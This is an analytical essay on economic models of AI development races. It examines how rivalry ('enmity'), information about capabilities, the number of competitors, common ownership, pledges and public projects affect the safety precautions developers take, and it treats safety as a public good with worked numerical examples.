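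Whether it is worse for teams to also know each other's capabilities depends on *e* and µ. When *e* = 1, the private case is mathematically the same as a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays its own bid. A team's capability corresponds to a bidder's valuation of the item, its score to the bid, and its safety to the bidder's profit from winning. The public case corresponds to an auction in which bidders know each other's valuations, so the winner only has to match the runner-up's valuation. In auction theory, the winner's average profit is the same in both auctions, so average safety would be µ/(*n* + 1) in both cases if safety could go above 1.

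With two teams and µ = 2, that average would be 0.67. Under private information it is 0.67, because the winner's safety never reaches the maximum before its capability does. Under public information, the leader's margin is more than 1 in a quarter of races, and the leader can't use the excess to become safer. Close races are still very dangerous, so average safety falls to 0.58, which accounts for the whole difference between the 33% and 42% risks in the table. With five teams, margins that large are rare, and the two risks are almost identical.

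The public risk grows relative to the private risk as µ rises. A dangerous winner requires every team to be weak under private information, but under public information two strong teams can produce one if their capabilities are close. With two teams and *e* = 1, doubling µ from 4 to 8 cuts the private risk from 8.3% to 2.1%, but the public risk only from 23% to 12%.

For any enmity below 1, public information is safer than private information if µ is low enough. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 42% under public information and 56% under private. Lowering *e* to 0.1 reduces these risks to 10% and 39%. A leader that can see it is ahead by 0.1 can then be totally safe, since its rival wouldn't take a serious risk to overtake it. Under private information, all the scores lie between 0 and 0.09, so even though teams hardly mind losing, one that became much more careful would fall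 behind less capable and less careful rivals.

The result doesn't mean that secrecy is always safer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers publishing code and scientific ideas, which would make developers' capabilities more equal. In a tight race, a leader that needed six more months to make its system controllable might have to give up its lead to get them. It might also be unable to accept a safety measure that slowed the system down. This resembles the public case, where the leader's margin limits how careful it can be. But sharing code changes developers' capabilities, while the 2013 comparison holds them fixed and changes only who knows them. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably beneficial.

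Safety also depends on how much luck affects who wins. In the 2013 model, the highest score wins even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, instead use a logit contest between two states, in which the runner-up can still win. They call how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning "decisiveness", and the 2013 model is the limit of infinite decisiveness. In their main simulation, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6, a level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Evenly matched rivals can no longer guarantee a win by spending slightly less on safety than each other, so they have much less reason to do it. Having no information remains at least as safe as having private information.

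Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by bluffing. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example is suggestive at best, because a count of missiles doesn't measure precautions, and because Khrushchev had misled the Americans, whereas a team in the private case knows the true odds.

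The no-information case is also hard to find in practice. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers that can test each other's released models know much more.

### Assumptions and objections

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and keeps it. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, one reader doubted that learning about one's own progress is dangerous, since a developer might take far more precautions if its leaders came to believe that their work threatened human survival. This is a good objection, because the teams in the model already know exactly how likely a disaster is at every safety level and can learn only about speed. The report mentions uncertainty about safety and a race that unfolds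 over time as possible refinements, but defends the simple version as "enough to gain useful insights". In games played over time, information can also help rivals hold back, because each can respond to what the other does.

Because teams choose only once, the model also leaves out changes in the race itself. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race became more decisive, and more dangerous, as the uncertainty shrank. A model with fixed decisiveness could not describe both the early and later years.

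The teams differ only in capability, so the model doesn't show whose enmity matters. In the public case, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e* because of what the runner-up would do, so if enmities differed, the runner-up's would determine the leader's safety. A leader with no hostility towards anyone would still have to cut corners if its closest rival were desperate to win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, also allows the leader and the laggard to differ in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the 2013 model with public information, a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous.

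The assumption that only the winner's precautions matter fits a disaster caused by the finished system, but it fits less well if teams also run dangerous tests during development. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, and find that teams then take fewer precautions because part of the benefit of a team's care goes to its rival. In the no-information case with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, safety falls from 1 to 0.5 if both teams' precautions count equally, and the risk rises from zero to 50%. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and a participant that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that only it bears. This removes the hazard externality central to the 2013 model.

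The model assumes that more safety always means less speed, since its score is *c* − *s*. It therefore can't support the claim that precautions slow a developer down, but it does show how much safety rivals would give up for speed if the claim were true. Later writers sometimes treat the assumption as a finding. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the 2016 article among works that have argued that racing means sacrificing some safety for advantage, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites it in a discussion of how reckless developers may finish first.

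Some early readers of the report thought the claim was one-sided, since accidents damage a company's reputation and carmakers advertise their safety features. Others replied that an organisation can protect its reputation by hiding accidents, as the Soviet Union tried to do after Chernobyl. This only partly answers the objection, because customers can still notice many failures that a company would like to hide. If reliability helps a developer win, its first precautions might raise its score, and only later ones would lower it. The model would then apply to those later precautions.

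Another participant in *AI arms race* asked whether anything in the model was specific to AI, since the same equations could describe bioengineering or a superweapon. A defender first replied that AI was different because a safe winner would gain everything and a disaster would harm everyone. The defender later conceded that the model fits many problems, but still suspected that it fits AI better than most. The report recommends the model for other technology races. This generality isn't a mistake, but it means that evidence that the model applies to AI has to come from outside it.

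The model also has no regulator. When a participant in the same discussion asked Stuart Armstrong about adding one, the only reply was a request for a link to the idea. Suppose a law requires every team to have a safety level of at least 0.5, in the public case with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The runner-up can no longer go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.5 plus its margin, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. The disaster risk falls from 42% to 11%. If the law only brought reckless leaders up to the minimum, the risk would be 30%. The rest of the improvement comes from leaders that can now exceed the minimum and still win. These figures assume that the regulator can measure safety and that no team is beyond its reach.

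## Winner-take-all payoffs and enmity

A developer can mind coming second for three reasons. If only one firm can win the prize, the loser gets nothing. If the winner only gains a head start, the loser still gets a smaller share of the market. And a developer may dislike or fear a rival's success regardless of its own profits. Armstrong and colleagues combined all three reasons in a single parameter, *e*, by giving the runner-up a payoff of 1 − *e*.

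### What goes into enmity

Suppose a developer values its own safe success at *W*, a rival's safe success at *L* and a disaster at *D*. On the 2013 model's scale from 0 to 1, its enmity is then

*e* = (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *D*)

The numerator is what the developer loses by coming second, and the denominator is what it loses in a disaster. The table applies the fraction to five kinds of loser. The last column gives the risk of disaster in a race between two such teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ = 2.

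| The loser's position | *W* | *L* | *D* | *e* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| Earns as much as the winner, but fears the winner's power | 10 | 10 − 10 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| Earns half as much as the winner | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Earns nothing, but keeps another business worth 10 that a disaster would destroy | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Earns nothing, and would lose a further 90 in a disaster | 10 | 0 | −90 | 0.1 | 5% |

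A team that would go bankrupt if it lost and a team that would prosper but fear the winner take the same risks. The last row is a winner-take-all market with very little enmity, because both teams fear disaster far more than losing. So evidence that a market has only one winner isn't enough to show that *e* is high.

Readers of the model have interpreted enmity differently. Gan interprets the 2016 version as being about the value of arriving first. Bova and colleagues suggest two reasons why enmity might be low: the first mover's advantage may be weak, or a disaster may threaten a wider economy that the other firms care about. The first reason raises *L* and the second lowers *D*, and we could not distinguish between them by observing the teams' safety levels.

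As in the two-firm example, the size of the prize makes no difference if a disaster destroys only the prize. But if each firm in a winner-take-all race also has a business worth 10 to lose, a prize of 10 gives *e* = 0.5 and a prize of 90 gives *e* = 0.9. Developers are therefore likely to take fewer precautions if they come to expect much more from AI than from everything else they own.

Some later models treat the parts of the payoff separately. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the current AI market in proportion to their speed and compete separately for a final prize. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a losing company keeps what it earned along the way but gets none of the prize. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models only the head start, as the first mover's market share, which lies between a half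 and the whole. If payoffs depended only on market share, a first mover with two-thirds of the market would earn twice as much as its rival, which corresponds to *e* = 0.5.

### States, and enmity above 1

The motives are easiest to tell apart when the players are states. Suppose a state values winning at 10. If its rival wins instead, it can still buy the rival's AI and gain 8, but it expects to lose security worth 12. Its payoff is then −4, compared with 0 for a disaster, so its enmity is 1.4 even though the market is not winner-take-all. For a firm, enmity above 1 is hard to imagine, since bankruptcy is rarely worse than a catastrophe that would also ruin the firm. But a government might well consider a rival's victory worse than a disaster if it expects conquest or permanent subordination to follow.

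Armstrong and colleagues mention enmities above 1 but don't analyze them. With two teams and µ = 2, extending their model from *e* = 1 to *e* = 2 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50% when the teams have no information, and from 33% to 56% when each knows only its own capability. The risk stays at 42% when both teams know both capabilities. The runner-up would now do anything to stop the leader, but it can't take fewer precautions than none, so it can't catch a leader whose safety level is no higher than its lead in capability.

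This isn't very reassuring, because a real state in this position could sabotage the leader's project or attack it, neither of which is in the model. Strong enough enmity also removes the reason to cooperate. If two teams are both totally safe, their combined payoff is 2 − *e*, so once *e* is above 2 they would jointly prefer a disaster to a fair race. With five teams, the cutoff is 1.25.

Wanting to win because a rival is reckless is different from enmity. A developer with no enmity would still rather build the AI itself if it thought its rival's system was more likely to cause a disaster. Better evidence about the rival's precautions would ease that worry, but a share of the rival's profits would not.

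### Owning part of a rival

Suppose the shareholders who control each of two firms also own part of the other, so they value a dollar of the rival's profit at 40 cents of their own firm's. In a winner-take-all race, losing is then worth 40% as much as winning instead of nothing, so *e* falls from 1 to 0.6. With µ = 2 and public information, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 27%.

Some companies hold stakes in more than one AI developer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft as an investor in both OpenAI and Inflection AI, and Nvidia as an investor in Inflection AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had invested in Anthropic.

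But in most of these cases only one company owns a stake in the other, and in the public-information case the leader's safety is limited by the runner-up's enmity, not its own. Suppose Anthropic led by a margin of 0.3 and Google came second. If Alphabet's stake lowered Google's enmity from 1 to 0.6, Anthropic could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.5 without being overtaken. If Google led by the same margin, the stake would not let it raise its safety level, because Anthropic would want to overtake it as much as before.

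Common ownership also works only if the shareholders can influence how fast the firm moves. An investor like Nvidia may not want to slow developers down, since it sells them chips and gains when they all spend more. The same stakes that make firms more careful can also raise prices, because an owner with shares in a rival minds less when that rival wins a customer, as well as when it wins the race.

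### Promises to share or to step aside

Bova and colleagues find that even a clear leader often gains from signing a donation pledge, although it has the most to give away. For example, if two firms have *e* = 1 and the leader's margin is 0.5, the leader's safety level without a pledge is 0.5, so it expects half the prize and its rival expects nothing. If both firms regard a donation to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, and they pledge 62.5% of the prize, the leader can be totally safe. Counting the value each firm places on the donations, the leader then expects 0.75 and its rival expects 0.375.

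The more dangerous the race, the more firms could dislike the donations and still sign the pledge. With two firms, µ = 2 and no knowledge of who is ahead, they would pledge the entire prize at *e* = 0.5 if they saw donations as up to about 40% as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 1, the limit is about 70%. A leader already far enough ahead to be totally safe would only lose by signing, but its signature isn't needed for safety. The harder problem is that Bova and colleagues' pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single holdout can block it.

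None of this helps much if the loser's objection isn't about money. A state that fears its rival's army will not feel safer if the rival gives its AI profits to charity. It would need some assurance about how the winner will use its power, which is much harder to write into a contract.

A runner-up can also promise to stop racing. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In the 2013 model, such a promise can greatly raise the leader's safety level. If three teams have capabilities of 2, 1.9 and 1.5, and *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.1, because the second team is just behind. If the second team steps aside, only the third can challenge the leader, whose safety level rises to 0.5.

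The charter's promise to step aside applies only if the leading project is safety-conscious, which creates a circular problem. A leader under pressure takes few precautions, so the runner-up can reasonably say the condition is not met and keep racing, which keeps up the pressure. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a new statement, *Our principles*, which no longer mentions stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The model predicts that losing the promise reduces safety if rivals had believed it.

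### Does the AI market have one winner?

The case for expecting one winner starts with the history of digital platforms. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe markets in which many firms lost money for years until one or a few remained and collected monopoly profits. They see some of the same forces in AI. Training costs are rising fast, so a market of a given size can support fewer developers, although the market is also growing. Users' conversations supply data for improving models, and better models attract more users. Users are also slow to change providers.

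Each force raises enmity, and so lowers predicted safety effort, if it makes second place worth less. The data loop looks weak so far. Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of improvement, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour firms that are behind if extra data soon stops helping. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, may yet pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

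Choi and colleagues point out that an AI agent that has learned its user's habits is hard to replace. This switching cost gives developers a reason to hurry, because it makes reaching new customers first more valuable. But it also lets a developer that already has many customers release a model late without losing them all. Switching costs should therefore make established developers more careful and newcomers less so.

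The strongest argument for expecting a single winner is that AI can speed up AI research. A developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, and Korinek and Vipra warn that its lead could keep growing until it dominates the market. The lead would not keep growing if further progress became difficult fast enough to cancel the advantage. Developers that believe in this feedback loop have good reason to cut corners now, because a developer in second place today could fall further behind every year. A developer that pulled far ahead could then be more careful, so the model predicts the least safety while the leaders are close together, as they are now.

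When Vipra and Korinek wrote in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead, and they saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. When users compared answers from two models, they preferred the top model to the fourth-ranked developer's best model only 58% of the time. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

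The leading models were still close in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But leads can reopen quickly. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

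Close competition has two opposite effects on safety. It suggests that coming second is survivable, which lowers enmity, *e*, but it also means that the leader's margin Δ is small. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, so halving both leaves it unchanged. People who argue that AI developers can relax because the market has room for several of them overlook the smaller margin.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The true lag may be longer, because developers may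 have had better unreleased models and because public tests can overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

A free model that catches up in a few months limits what the winner can charge, which lowers enmity and should make developers more careful. It also limits how long they can delay release for more testing. If each extra month of testing shortens the lead by a month, a developer three months ahead can test for three months before customers can get an equally good model for free.

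In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The decline starts at 66% a quarter and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly before competition and better technology bring the price down.

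Falling prices are weaker evidence against a single winner than they appear. In the main example, the cost of answering a hard science question fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, but both models compared came from OpenAI. A monopolist whose costs fell that fast would probably cut its prices too. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because leading models are also becoming cheaper to run.

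A short-lived premium makes permanent victory less likely, which favours safety, but it also makes each delay more expensive. If the profit from a new capability fell by 66% every quarter, a developer that released it one quarter late would miss 66% of the capability's total profit, compared with 32% if profit fell by 32% a quarter. Developers could therefore feel strong pressure to release each model early even if none of them could win the market permanently.

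Developers are racing for more than today's market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that generative AI sales were $3 billion in 2023, when companies were already investing heavily in the hope of much larger rewards. They write that if AI learns to do all cognitive work, its market could be the entire economy. Enmity depends on what developers expect to lose by coming second in that future market. A developer that believes in a runaway research loop may act as if *e* were close to 1, even while it sells its models at cost to customers who could easily switch to a competitor.

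## Whether more rivals mean less safety

A new competitor can affect a race in three ways. It may take chips and researchers from the existing firms, so that the industry has no more resources than before. It may bring resources of its own. It may also add a new source of danger, if its experiments could cause a disaster even when it doesn't win. A merger or break-up of AI companies mostly redistributes existing resources, while a start-up with new funding adds resources and possibly danger.

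### Splitting a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety spending lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the conditional risk (the probability of disaster given that somebody builds AGI) rises.

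The following example uses a different model from theirs but produces the same pattern. Each firm spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of building AGI in any month is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it builds AGI first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability *x*. If there is no disaster, the winner gains 10 and the other firms get nothing. If there is a disaster, every firm loses 20. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take six months on average. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

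When *n* firms all choose the same *x*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the arrival of AGI is worth

*a* = 10(1 − *x*)/*n* − 20*x*

to each of them on average. Because arrival lies in the future, the race is worth *U* = *aX*/(0.1 + *X*) today, where *X* is the industry's rate of success per year.

A firm's own AGI is worth 10 − 30*x* to it on average, and its chance of building one is proportional to *x*. A little more speed therefore adds to its winnings at the rate 10 − 60*x*. But finishing sooner also means giving up *U*, the value of letting the race continue. The firm's best choice makes the two equal, which gives

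*x* = (10 − *U*)/60

As more firms join, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but a disaster would harm it as much as before. *U* therefore falls and *x* rises. The table compares splitting a fixed pool of resources among the firms with giving each firm the resources it has in the two-firm case.

| Firms | Fixed pool: risk of disaster | Years to AGI | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Fixed resources per firm: risk of disaster | Years to AGI |
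|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 5.7 | 7.3 | 10.8% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 15.1% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 15.1% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 17.7% | 2.8 | −0.8 | 17.8% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 19.8% | 2.5 | −2.4 | 20.5% | 1.0 |

With five firms, whether the newcomers brought their own resources has little effect on the risk but a large effect on the timing. If safety knowledge also improved over time, as it does in Gan's model, the faster race would be more dangerous than these figures suggest.

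### Racing at a loss

The fourth column turns negative when the number of firms rises from two to three, so the example has a critical market size like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find. Above that size, firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI.

With three firms sharing the pool, a firm gains 4.7 on average if it builds AGI first and loses 3.5 if a rival does, because of the danger. Each firm wins only a third of the time, so it expects to lose 0.8. Dropping out would be worse, because the firm would give up its chance at the 4.7 and still face the danger from its rivals. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". If the three could decide together, they would put only 4.8% of their resources into speed. AGI would take about ten years, and each firm would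 expect to gain 2.2 from its arrival.

In the example, the critical size is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss from a disaster, so five firms are above it unless the prize is at least three times the loss. With three firms, doubling the loss to 40 makes each firm more careful and lowers the risk from 17.7% to 11%, but each firm's expected loss from AGI grows from 0.8 to 1.4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the same risk term appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. It doesn't cancel in the example because a firm's own precautions make its own AGI safer. Whether fear of disaster slows a race depends on how much developers think their own precautions reduce the risk.

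Racing at a loss could explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that their calls for regulation may not be purely public-spirited, since a common rule would also relieve the pressure on their own firms. But such calls don't show that the industry has passed the critical size. In the example, two firms expect to gain from AGI, yet they would still do better under a rule that cut their spending on speed from 15.1% to 6.2%.

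### When more resources make firms safer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on conditional risk changes sign at the critical market size. The example suggests that this is because firms discount AGI's value less when it is closer. If that value is positive, *U* rises, and firms put a smaller share of their resources into speed because they have more expected gain to protect. If the value is negative, *U* falls further below zero, and they put a larger share into speed.

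Doubling each firm's resources cuts the risk from 10.8% to 8.8% for a lone firm, but raises it from 20.5% to 20.7% when there are five. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry, and would reduce it only slightly in this five-firm example. The number of firms affects risk much more than their resources do. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities.

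The analysis so far assumes that a firm can invest in safety only by giving up speed. Gan (2026) shows in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a firm can also move computing power to safety research from serving customers. In the baseline calibration, making this shift early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. In Gan's model, a regulator imposes the shift. A firm that made it alone would serve its customers worse, and the more rivals it had, the more easily those customers could leave.

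### Mergers, commitments and a public competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. In the example, merging five firms into three lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points, while merging two into one lowers it by 6.3, because a lone firm has nobody to overtake. The merger into a single firm also delays AGI by more than two years, which would be a loss to the public if AGI turned out to be safe.

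A firm can also gain by committing itself to go slower, because its rivals may then slow down too. Suppose one of two firms binds itself to put 12% of its resources into speed instead of 15.1%. The other firm then does best to cut its own share to 14.2%. The value of the race rises from 0.91 to 1.00 for the committed firm and to 1.46 for its rival. But once the rival has slowed down, the first firm would do better to go back up to 14.9%, so here too the commitment has to be binding.

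Extra rivals can make a company's commitment to restraint less effective. In Gan's main model, a small act of restraint by one of *N* companies makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company has at stake apart from the prize. Any prize is large enough with two companies, but with five it must be more than 15 times that stake. If it is smaller, the others speed up.

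Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can reduce risk, and the Harris School describes such a project as a way to encourage private firms to be more careful. Suppose a public project competes with two private firms, has the same resources as each of them, and puts 5% of its resources into speed. If the firms gain nothing from the project's success, they raise the share they put into speed slightly, from 15.1% to 15.6%, but the risk still falls to 14.1% because the careful project sometimes wins. If the project's safe success is worth 5 to each firm, perhaps because they can use the technology, they lower their share to 14.4% and the risk falls to 13.0%. The benefit of a public project therefore depends on how it would share its results as well as on how careful it is.

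### Other models

In one version of his main model, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger doesn't change when a company joins, as long as all companies put the same share of computing power into research. Each company then accounts for a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to beat, so it races harder.

In another version, each company adds the same danger no matter how many there are. The pressure to hurry can then fall as the number of companies grows, because more of them compete for one prize while each would still lose its entire existing business in a catastrophe. If the prize is worth three times one company's existing business, the pressure is greatest with three companies and is the same with five as with two. In each of Gan's calibrated cases, the total danger still rises as the number of companies goes from one to five, because there are more places where something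 can go wrong.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how far firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when a rival stops, no firm will go beyond a certain ceiling. They prove this for two firms and note that the argument extends to more. With the numbers from one of their examples, in which firms compete for market share, adding a third firm would raise the ceiling by about 14%, and adding any number of firms would raise it by no more than about 35%. The ceiling rises because a firm with more rivals has a smaller market share and so more to take from others, but the rise is limited because a firm's share can't fall below zero.

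| Model | Effect of another rival | When the effect changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loury | Each firm does less research | A lone firm may do more when its first rival arrives |
| Lee and Wilde | Each firm does more research | Each does less if firms pay the whole cost up front and at least two already compete |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually a higher risk of disaster | Risk can fall if teams know only their own capability and precautions cost little speed |
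| Gan | Each company races harder | Each may race less hard if every company brings its own danger |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms go further before stopping | No change if being ahead doesn't win a larger share |

### The case for more rivals

Nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI reliably safe, which is a good reason to want several developers trying different approaches. If each of five developers had an independent 30% chance of finding a method that works, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would succeed. The others could then adopt the method if they learned of it before anyone built a dangerous system.

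By the same arithmetic, adding developers also raises the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the overall risk would be 23%. Whether extra rivals help or harm safety therefore depends largely on whether one success can protect everyone or one failure can harm everyone.

Rivals may also not be very independent. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that compete for positions in public rankings of language models. Developers that turn resources into capabilities in similar ways can all end up building similar systems. Those with different strengths can specialise, and their overall scores may converge even while their systems remain different. Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment is more likely when firms' technologies are more alike. One plausible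 reason is that a firm using a different technology has less need to be first, because it can hope to succeed where the first mover fails. If so, a newcomer that copies the leader adds to the pressure to deploy early but adds little chance of success if the leader fails.

Competition also lets customers leave an unsafe firm. A bank whose AI agent keeps making costly mistakes can switch suppliers only if another one exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. However, it also cites signs that firms neglect catastrophic risks, such as reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers punish visible failures that hurt them. They have much less reason to pay to protect strangers,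 and after a large enough catastrophe they would have no chance to switch.

A world with one developer would also depend on one system, so a hidden flaw could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. With several systems, some would probably keep working when another failed. A sole developer might turn its economic dominance into political control.

Having separate developers may even slow the most dangerous stage of progress, if they don't share what their AI systems discover about building better AI. In the scenarios in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AGI arrives soonest under global competition, after about nine years. The next step, to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), takes about 4.4 years, which is longer than when developers share openly, even though the competitors put more effort into research. However, that step also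 starts earlier, and the scenarios illustrate mechanisms and aren't forecasts.

A merged developer could get some of these benefits without a race by paying several teams to try different approaches. But its customers would still have no other developer to buy from, and the same managers could overrule every team.

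## Safety as a public good and free riding

A safety method that one developer discovers and shares can protect every other developer's users. The developer that paid for the research gets only part of that benefit, so it may do less research than would be best for everyone. A statement agreed at a meeting in Venice, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for recognising AI safety as "a global public good", though that description fits some parts of AI safety much better than others.

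### Which parts of safety are public goods

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses the standard economic definition. A public good is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from benefiting. A stable climate is both. Fish in the ocean are non-excludable but rivalrous, because a fish can be caught only once. An academic journal is non-rivalrous but excludable, because the publisher can charge for access. Economists call goods of this last kind club goods.

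| Part of AI safety | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the provider exclude people? | Public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Yes |
| Secret safety research | No | Yes | No, a club good |
| An avoided catastrophe | No | No | Yes |
| Public trust in AI | No | No | Yes, though one firm's accident can damage it |
| The reliability of one firm's product | Mostly no | Yes, by charging for the product | Mostly not |

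A developer can recover what it spends on reliability because customers pay for it, but it can't charge its rivals or the rest of the world for preventing a catastrophe. Free riding means contributing less to a public good because you benefit from others' contributions anyway.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has commercial as well as safety value. They suggest that governments should specifically support the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts the biggest shortfall in exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and produces ideas that other firms can use. It recommends public grants, and suggests that compulsory insurance could also help if developers had to join a mutual insurer that funded safety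 research for all of them.

Some safety techniques also make AI more capable, so publishing everything isn't always the best choice. Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The expected amount of free riding depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared three rules, in which the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' total work or on the wall's lowest point, and if the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

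Suppose a catastrophe would cost each developer 10 and each unit of safety effort costs 1. If *X* is the effort that determines the risk, the probability of catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*), so each unit removes 63% of the remaining risk. The marginal benefit of effort to one developer is 10 times the current risk, so a developer on its own would stop when the risk reached 10%, where that benefit equals the cost of 1. Five developers would together lose 50 in a catastrophe, so it may be in their joint interest to reduce the risk further.

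| Rule | Effort that counts | Risk if five developers choose separately | Risk if they choose jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The total | 10% | 2% |
| Weakest link | The smallest | From 10% to 100% | 10% |
| Best shot | The largest | 10% | 2% |

Safety may depend on the sum of developers' efforts, as it might if they all added to a shared collection of safety tests and known flaws. Developers who decide separately how much to contribute stop when the risk reaches 10%, however many of them there are. The level of risk that is best for them as a group falls as more developers share the benefit. If one developer would lose 20 in a catastrophe and the others would lose 10, only that developer contributes, and it reduces the risk to 5%.

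With two such developers, the one with more at stake could do better by moving first and visibly refusing to contribute. The other would then do the work but stop at 10%. The first developer's expected cost would fall from 4 to 2, but the risk of catastrophe would double.

If thieves could do equal damage with any developer's model, they would steal the worst-protected one, so security would be a weakest-link problem and any protection beyond that level would be wasted. Developers have no incentive to free ride in this case, because a developer that cuts its effort lowers everyone's protection, including its own. But they need to trust each other to keep effort high, because each wants to match the least careful developer. Any shared level of effort from zero up to the joint optimum is therefore an equilibrium. If one developer moves first and the others can see its choice, it can choose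 the joint optimum and expect them to match it.

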